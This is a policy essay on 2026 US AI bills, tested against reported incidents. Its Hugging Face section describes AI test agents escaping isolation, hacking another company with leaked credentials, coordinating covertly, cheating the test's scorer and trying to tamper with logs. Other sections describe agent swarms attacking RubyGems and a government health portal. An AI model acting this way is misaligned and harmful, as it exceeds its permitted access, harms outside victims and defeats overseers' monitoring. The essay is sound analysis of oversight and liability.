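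False alarms are also likely, because officials would act on early and incomplete evidence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports letting the government restrict dangerous technology, but he called the concern behind the June order vague, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Any developer might call the concern about its own model vague, so officials need a standard test.

The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. A Secretary who published no methods could skip the assessment. Congress should require Commerce to publish its methods, including a comparison with models that attackers can already get.

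A wrongful stop also hurts people who depend on the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity industry when Anthropic switched off its models in June. In the Birch case, utilities might be using the same model to find flaws in their own control systems. A full shutdown would stop that work, while the attackers would still have the code they already obtained.

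Section 8 allows an order limited to particular users or purposes, but it doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work. Lieu's bill is better here because it requires orders to be proportionate and requires CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Congress could add both requirements to section 8.

The best argument for letting an agency act before a judge rules is that waiting could be dangerous. A judge may need time to understand the evidence, and some of it may be classified. If the Birch jailbreak is real, an attack could come while lawyers are still preparing their filings. Mistakenly stopping a model for a few days would usually do less harm than a blackout that officials could have prevented.

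That argument supports a short agency order better than one lasting 45 days. Federal surveillance law already works similarly. In an emergency, the Attorney General can immediately authorize electronic surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days.

Anthropic (2026) listed a version of this in the June policy framework on which it based its draft. Under that version, an agency could impose a temporary restriction in an imminent emergency, and the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The published accounts of the draft mention only a request to a judge, so the draft may omit the emergency restriction, which was the framework's best idea.

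Congress could combine the two approaches by letting Commerce stop a model immediately for seven days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. Seven days may not be enough to test a difficult claim, so the judge could grant a brief extension on limited evidence and require more evidence for a second. If Commerce acted against Birch on a Monday, the case would be before a judge by the following Monday.

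## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, tested against the bills

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models, data and code. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out multi-step tasks. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack another company. Most of the bills seem to be written for released products, so an accident inside a laboratory is a hard test for them.

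### What happened

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, and it relied on isolating the agents from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI used internally and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

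The agents got out through flaws in an internal service. They expanded their access using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for material that would help them solve the test. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories.

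OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the agents' behavior (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been coordinating through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's figures as relayed in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

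Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack, among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

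OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity on the internal network to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. It took that installation offline, tightened access and reported the flaw to the service's developer, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

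Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the warnings and OpenAI's response to them, which matter most for deciding whether the company broke a reporting duty or was careless. On those questions, the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, though it is fairly damaging to the company.

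### Bills that act at release

The American AI Security Act from Gottheimer and Lawler would send a model to the NSA before its developer deploys it. Warner's bill requires access 21 days before a model enters commerce. Neither would have covered the research prototype, because OpenAI never planned to deploy or sell it. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program is also a condition of deployment.

These bills could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but reviewers of the public version would have learned little about how OpenAI isolated its own tests. The agents using GPT-5.6 Sol in July ran without the public version's classifiers.

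The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar differs because it covers development. The prototype could clearly get into secured systems without authorization, so building it would have been illegal if meeting that one criterion is enough.

Mandatory testing could make this kind of accident more common. The agents escaped from a test run with the safeguards off, which is the kind of test a government reviewer would want. If Congress requires more of these tests, it should also set rules for isolating them, and those rules should bind the NSA and CAISI as well as the developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could set such rules for large developers by including them in the minimum requirements for their safety frameworks.

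### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Lieu's bill would probably not have applied to the attack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, which excludes the prototype. OpenAI did offer GPT-5.6 Sol, but if each model counts separately, it fails the bill's revenue test because it wasn't on sale in 2025.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the whole attack took place during a test. Lieu could answer that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in one, so the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's network. The second reading seems more sensible, but a company facing a fine of $2 million a day would contest it.

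Apart from these limits, the bill covers the attack well. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI hadn't intended, and their attempts to tamper with logs look like concealment from a monitoring system. Congress could fix most of the problem by extending the bill to internal use and limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

### The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty

The FRONTIER Act fits the attack much better. It applies to a company because of the models it has trained, whether or not it sells them, and it makes losing control of a model a reportable incident. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it still controlled agents that were taking over another company's servers.

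The attempts to tamper with logs might count separately, as deception that gets around a developer's controls. The bill excludes deception in a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI designed this test to provoke hacking. The government would still have to show that the deception indicated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is less clear when OpenAI knew enough to start the 72-hour period. The table gives the deadline for each possible start date and adds the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline as if that bill had applied.

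| What OpenAI knew | Date | FRONTIER Act deadline | Kill Switch Act deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team had seen agents reach the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to get around the network | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had taken administrator control of that service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| A new alert showed unexpected behavior by the models | 19 July | 22 July | 3 August |
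| Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

If the reporting deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI could easily have met it, because it went public the next day. If it ran from 5 July, Commerce should have had a report three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could reply that on 5 July it knew only of damage inside its own network. The May date is harder to dismiss, because agents had reached the internet by then. A company that was due to report on 29 May and reported on 21 July would be 53 days late, and at $1 million a day a court could fine it up to $53 million.

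When the reporting clock starts depends on whose knowledge counts. The team that saw the agents in May knew something had gone wrong, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the significance of the message board in early July. If only those leaders' knowledge counts, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report. Congress should start the clock when any employee responsible for testing or security has the information. That would produce some false alarms, but a short preliminary report could limit the work they create.

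An earlier report might still not have prevented the attack. A report on 8 July would have described agents that broke into one of OpenAI's own services. Officials might have taken no action, or they could have asked why the tests had resumed a day earlier. Other parts of the bill would probably have come too late. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior emerged more than two months before the attack, but a verifier has to report only every six months. A quarterly summary of internal risks, due around the end of June, would have mentioned the behavior only if OpenAI had already considered it a catastrophic risk.

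The duty also requires developers to tell only the government. As early as 13 May, one of OpenAI's agents had used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file. With that information, Hugging Face could have canceled the credential and looked for others. Congress should make developers warn any outside organization whose systems their agents have entered without permission, at the same time as they report to Commerce.

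### Whether Commerce could have stopped the model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so the Secretary of Commerce could in principle have ordered OpenAI to stop using the prototype. But the Secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the break-in itself came close to posing one.

Commerce could have argued that if the agents could take administrator control of parts of a technology company in 13 hours, they might have done the same to a hospital network. OpenAI would have answered that the agents were looking for test material and had no reason to attack a hospital. Commerce has the better argument, because the agents had already attacked a company without being asked to, but a court could reasonably want more evidence that a disaster was close. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade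 a judge of a similar danger before anything stopped.

By 20 July an order would have added little, because OpenAI had begun shutting down the tests, and it stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. An order would have been far more useful before 11 July, but Commerce would have known about the problem then only if OpenAI had reported one of the earlier warnings.

### The Medicare portal

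Another breach involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, lists an Australian government website containing health information among the targets of rogue agents. The dates, which are less firmly established than those for Hugging Face, are 18 June for the access, August for the discovery and 10 September for the notice. If they are right, notice came 84 days after the access.

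If an American developer had lost control of the agent and discovered the breach itself in August, its deadline under the FRONTIER Act would have fallen between 4 August (for a discovery on 1 August) and 3 September (for a discovery on 31 August). Notice on 10 September would have been at least a week late. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline, that notice would have been on time only if the developer had discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

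The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents doesn't depend on where the victim is, so the bill would probably have covered the breach. But the developer would have had to report it only to the Commerce Department, and the bill wouldn't have required anyone to tell Australia. If a customer had instructed the agent to break in, the developer might not have had to report the breach. The Kill Switch Act would have applied only if the agent ran on a system that met the bill's tests for revenue and outside use.

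An emergency order under Section 8 would have been hard to justify. A leak of health records can do serious harm, but it is unlikely to injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property. The section therefore offers little protection against the theft of private data, even on a large scale.

### Who could sue under existing law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Victims can also sue the hacker, but they usually must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face must have spent far more than that on its response. The Australian government could probably sue too, because the law covers many computers abroad and lets foreign governments bring claims.

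Intent is the difficulty in both cases. A court can't convict a model, so prosecutors would need a person or company that meant to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and nothing made public contradicts this. Prosecutors could argue that the company deliberately ignored the signs, but that is hard to reconcile with its repairs on 5 and 6 July. Victims also can't sue under the statute over negligently designed software.

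Ordinary users can face the same question. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. Wanting a place in the class does not mean the user wanted the agent to break in.

Hugging Face could instead sue OpenAI for negligence under state law, where it wouldn't need to show intent. But courts in many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A victim also has to prove what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, calls this an "impossible burden". Hugging Face has more evidence than most victims would, because OpenAI has published a long report on its own mistakes.

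### The liability bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Representative Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act six days later, according to Targeted News Service. Hawley had introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in 2025.

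| Measure | Who could sue | Whom they could sue | The main question in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (in force) | Victims; prosecutors can bring charges | The hacker | Did somebody intend the unauthorized access? |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general, and presumably victims | Developers and operators of agents | Were the safeguards reasonable, or was the use reckless? |
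| CLAIM Act (draft) | Third parties whom agents have harmed | Developers | Still open to change |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, among others | Developers, and sometimes the businesses that deploy a system | Was the product defective, or did the developer fail to warn? |

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when they "knew, or had reason to know" what an agent could do. OpenAI plainly knew, because it was testing hacking ability. The words "reason to know" matter for other developers, because without them a company could reduce its legal risk by never testing its models.

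A case over the Hugging Face attack would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. The company had isolated the agents, and when the isolation failed in early July, it fixed the problem within two days. The agents then used a different, previously unknown flaw. But OpenAI had already seen its agents break out, and it restarted the tests soon after finding that they had taken over an internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A jury could side with either company, though Hugging Face would have a much stronger case than under current law.

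The bill's section on operators covers anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Software can't really be reckless, so the final text should make clear that the operator must be the reckless one. Hawley himself wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Under that test, the man who wanted a fitness class would probably not be liable, while someone who let an agent keep running after it had stolen data would be.

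It is harder to say how closely a careful operator has to watch its agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail. He said companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems instead, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). A court would have few established standards for deciding whether that is enough.

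The criminal penalties go too far. Murphy says executives should face prison for the damage their products do, but the bill's standard, failing to take reasonable care when you had reason to know of a danger, is close to ordinary negligence. Courts usually reserve prison for people who at least knowingly took a serious risk. Congress could keep the bill's standard for civil suits and require recklessness for criminal cases. If it doesn't, a company's lawyers might also advise it to publish much less after the next accident than OpenAI did after this one.

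Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties, who have no contract with the developer, to sue, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. AI companies use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright points to one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause doesn't bind a third party whose computers the agent attacks, but that victim still needs a legal claim against the developer, which Trahan's bill could supply.

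The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, and in some cases strict liability, which means paying even if they were careful. A business that deployed the system could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This approach suits a faulty agent that somebody bought, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because product law normally covers things that a company sells or distributes, and the prototype was neither sold nor distributed. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has the same weakness, because it would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm on those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems.

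### When the damage is larger than the company

Hawley predicted at the hearing that AI companies would give more attention to how they train agents if they knew they would be liable. He is probably right about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where a developer can afford the damages. Liability is a much weaker incentive to prevent a disaster, because the damages could exceed everything the company has.

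Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk each year of causing a $100 billion attack. The expected damage is $1 billion a year (1% of $100 billion), but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million (1% of $10 billion), since bankruptcy ends its liability. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $300 million a year would therefore cost much less than the damage it prevented, but more than the company could expect to save. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

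Insurance would help if Congress required it. An insurer that had to cover $50 billion would want to inspect the developer's safeguards, and would charge more if they were weak. But insurers may refuse to sell that much coverage for a risk nobody can estimate well, and Congress would then have to choose between a lower limit and a government guarantee. For the largest harms, liability can supplement preventive rules but can't replace them.

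### When nobody can trace the attack

Liability also weakens when victims can't find out who harmed them. If only one attack in four could be traced, the company in the example would expect to lose $25 million a year instead of $100 million. In May 2026, somebody used hundreds of packages to attack RubyGems, a registry that programmers use to share code. RubyGems had to pause new signups. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers only later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

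A bill from Gottheimer and Lawler would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The standards would help a website recognize a legitimate shopping agent but would do little about agents that log in with other people's credentials, as the ones at Hugging Face did.

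Records are more useful in those cases. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their own data, and OpenAI had kept enough files to match the credentials. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, the developer has no such records, and the operator can delete any records left on the machine. Even if the victim identified the model, the developer might be abroad and the user might be unknown.

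For models that developers run themselves, Congress could require the developers to record what their agents do and to search those records when another company discloses an attack. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found the evidence that its own agents might be responsible only three days later, after an unrelated alert.

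## How soon a federal law could take effect

A bill has to pass both chambers and survive any presidential veto before its deadlines start to run. Many of the duties in the current AI bills would then still have to wait for an agency to write rules. In March 2022, Congress passed a law to make companies report serious cyber incidents, but by early December 2026 no company was yet required to file a report under it.

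### The last weeks of the old Congress

Representative Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that "it can be done in a lame duck session." But Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Republicans decide which bills reach the House floor until January. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which will give him more influence next year than it does now.

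Passing a bill late in this Congress would also make it easier for the president to block. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and if Congress has adjourned by the end of that time, an unsigned bill dies. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so President Trump could block any bill that reached him after 22 December by not signing it. He could veto an earlier bill, and Congress would have little time to override him. Crowell & Moring thought the outgoing Congress might act on exports of AI chips, but a law on frontier models before January looks very unlikely.

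The Senate came closest to a bipartisan bill in September. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican leader, discussed a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, much of their motivation came from the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

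On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill within a week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window before the elections essentially shut. By 29 September, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

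Those talks do not appear to have produced a bill. Cruz still sounded interested in November. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, he said that members of both parties were already talking about next year and that he hoped they would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk." He will no longer chair the committee by then, but a Democratic bill will need Republican votes, and his would be useful.

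### Votes in the new Congress

With at least 259 seats, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56 votes, and most bills need 60 to end debate, so they must win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if no Democrat defected.

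The biggest uncertainty is whether Trump would veto a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in mid-September as still opposed to regulation. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, which did not rule out later regulation, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. He has praised the companies for accepting outside auditors, so he might find it awkward to veto a bill that requires them, but he might also say that the accord makes the bill unnecessary.

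An episode in Utah suggests that the president won't support a bill just because it is modest. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, and safety incidents to be reported to a state office within 15 days. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties. Nobody outside the White House can tell whether officials disliked the duties or disliked a state imposing them. If they disliked a state imposing them, the president might sign a federal bill that replaced state laws.

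Democrats also have to agree among themselves on who writes the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants a joint committee of both chambers. Van Hollen lost the race for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer hasn't taken a position on the idea. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions.

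A new committee would need members, staff and rules before it could hold a hearing, so it would probably slow down the first bill even if it improved later ones. The existing committees have texts to work from. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was working with their incoming heads to "hit the ground running in January". But she promised "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers. A bill that broad would have to go through many committees, so it would move more slowly than a short bill on frontier models.

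The House has a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Its leaders are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who co-sponsored Lieu's bill. A caucus can't approve legislation, but it can help find the Republican votes.

### What the states already require

Republicans and the technology industry mostly want a federal AI law for relief from state laws. Democrats can therefore bargain by offering preemption, the power of a federal statute to displace state law. The value of that offer depends on what state laws now require.

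| State law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess severe risks and publish a framework; undergo outside evaluation | Probably 2027 or later |

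The California and New York laws put their heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress opens, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois date is less certain. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the Illinois bill as having passed by early June, when the federal draft came out, and an Illinois law passed by the end of May normally takes effect the following 1 January unless it sets another date.

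California added two more AI laws in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations, with a date of 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. LaCasse points out that neither law requires a kill switch.

A company that complies with California's law already has a published framework and a way of reporting incidents, so it would have to do little more to meet the first federal duties. The industry worries that many more laws like California's could follow, each with its own definitions and deadlines.

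### Three offers on state law

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use the models. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. But the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

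Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the draft would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel on 1 December that Keith covered. But he left some room for compromise at the same panel. He wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The sponsors next tried a similar division.

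The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, narrowed the override to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but dropped the time limit. In those areas, a state could not adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States would keep their general laws, their rules for users and for protecting minors, and their own purchasing rules. Whistleblower protection isn't among the three areas, so that part of California's law would probably survive. A state could probably also require a kill switch.

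The word "new" is ambiguous. It might mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would stay in force. Or it might mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case Illinois couldn't enforce an evaluation rule that reached more companies than the federal one. The ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which somewhat supports the second reading. So does the statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill creates "a uniform national standard." Congress should remove the ambiguity by naming the state laws it means to displace.

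The ban on state rules also covers more companies than the federal duties do. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the ban protects anyone who builds an AI model, and its clause on reporting covers incidents involving any AI model. The federal reporting duty applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer trained a smaller model that was very good at hacking and lost control of it, federal law would not require a report, and no state could require one either. This gap is hard to defend for dangerous cyber capabilities, because the computation needed to reach a given level of skill keeps falling. The ban should apply only to developers that have a matching federal duty.

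Trahan has since changed her offer. The new version, which she summarized on 19 November, would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does and displace weaker ones. Lieu also says he would reject a federal law that bars stricter state rules. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set minimum requirements that states could exceed. Neither had published the text of their bill by the end of November.

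If the federal law is a floor, someone has to decide which law protects people more, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. Suppose a state made developers report within 15 days when a customer used their model to break into a hospital. The FRONTIER Act has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, but its list of incidents doesn't include this one. If courts compared the laws duty by duty, the state rule would survive and the company would file reports with both Washington and the state. If they compared the laws as a whole, the outcome would be hard to predict. Comparing each duty separately is the better rule, and the bill should specify it.

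The industry gets little from a floor. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said on the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not." His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group attributes to faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is of little use for judging a narrow override for a few frontier developers.

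The industry's bargaining position has weakened too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium didn't come with federal safety rules, so the vote doesn't prove that senators would reject one that did. The executive branch has also tried to weaken state laws, most recently through a proposal in which the Federal Trade Commission calls some of them "impliedly preempted". These attempts can be challenged in court, so companies that want certainty have to get it from Congress.

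Democrats could therefore get a federal floor through the House early in 2027, with or without Obernolte, but it could then stall in the Senate or be vetoed. Trump would be more likely to sign a ceiling, but many Democrats would oppose it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested on the panel that Congress match the strongest protections that states have adopted. States would then have less reason to object to a uniform rule, at least until the technology changed. An expiry date would address much of the concern about changing technology, because Congress would have to revisit the rule or let states regulate again. A strong federal standard with a narrow, temporary override of state law seems the likeliest basis for a deal, though no party had publicly offered one by early December.

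### The 2022 reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives some idea of what happens after a bill passes. It will require companies in 16 sectors, including energy, finance and health care, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The act had support from both parties, and the duty is simple to describe.

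In March 2022, Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and 18 months after the proposal to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, which made the final rule due in October 2025. The agency missed that deadline and a later target of May 2026 (Poireault 2026, *US*). It then missed a September target and sent the rule to the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Companies could still press for changes during that review, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

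National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law. By early December 2026, CISA was 14 months past the statutory deadline.

An AI law should move faster than CISA's rule, mainly because it would cover far fewer companies. CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to about 316,000 organizations, from hospitals to chemical plants, and many of them had reason to argue over the details. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties might apply to a dozen developers. But Congress gave CISA about three and a half years to write one rule, while the FRONTIER Act gives a new office with no dedicated funding 180 days to write several. The office would also have to defend its choices against companies that can afford excellent lawyers.

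More importantly, CIRCIA's reporting duties don't bind anyone until the final rule takes effect, so every delay at CISA delayed them. But some of the FRONTIER Act's duties have dates in the statute itself, so a late rule wouldn't postpone them.

The government will also get some information about AI-enabled attacks from CIRCIA reports before it gets any through an AI law. A hospital that suffers a serious network intrusion will have to report it, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. But the hospital may not know which model was involved.

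### A law signed on 1 March 2027

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, and the president signs it on 1 March 2027. Suppose also that Lieu's Kill Switch Act becomes law the same day and that the agencies meet every deadline. Enactment by 1 March would be extremely fast, only 57 days after the new Congress opens. As of September, LegiScan listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

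These dates can be compared with how fast a capability spreads if we assume that an American company also releases a closed model with a new hacking skill on 1 March. AISI estimated from earlier models that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. If that holds, an open-weight model will have the same skill between 1 July and 1 October 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, model reports and override of state laws start |
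| 30 May 2027 | Homeland Security's rules under the Kill Switch Act are due |
| 1 July 2027 | An open-weight model matches the new skill, if the lag is four months |
| 28 August 2027 | Commerce's rules on frameworks and verifiers are due, along with its system for incident reports |
| 1 October 2027 | An open-weight model matches the new skill, if the lag is seven months |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must publish frameworks, hire auditors and register |
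| 28 August 2028 | Very large developers must have a verifier, if Commerce licensed the first one on 28 August 2027 |
| 28 February 2029 | The first report on whether safeguards are adequate is due, six months later |

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order on the law's first day, because that power can be used before any rules are written. The Secretary must first consult the Under Secretary for AI Security. That post wouldn't exist until the bill passed, but the Secretary could fill it without a Senate vote. The clause that rules out other routes, such as export-control letters, would also take effect that day.

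Developers would also immediately have to warn law enforcement of the most urgent incidents and publish their model reports, although those reports would include little about catastrophic risk until the company had a framework. The ordinary 72-hour report to Commerce might have to wait, because the bill requires developers to send it through a system that Commerce has 180 days to build.

On these assumptions, the government could stop the closed model, and might have Kill Switch rules in place, before an open-weight model caught up. Incident reporting would start during the period when such an open-weight model was likely to appear. The published frameworks would come five to eight months too late for this skill, and the first judgment on whether anyone's safeguards were adequate would come about a year and a half too late.

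These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Each month Congress takes beyond 1 March delays every legal date by a month, and new rules normally take effect at least 30 days after an agency publishes them. The lag could also be shorter or longer than AISI's range. The closed developer might have a model with the skill internally for weeks before releasing it, and a framework would be most useful during those weeks.

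Agencies may also miss their deadlines. If Commerce overran its August 2027 deadline by 14 months, as CISA has so far done with CIRCIA, it would issue the rules for licensing verifiers on 28 October 2028. Very large developers wouldn't need a verifier until October 2029 at the earliest, and the first report could come as late as April 2030. The bill sets no date by which Commerce must license anyone, so a shortage of qualified applicants could delay the first report further. The frameworks would still be due in March 2028, but without Commerce's minimum requirements, companies would have only the statute's general list to follow.

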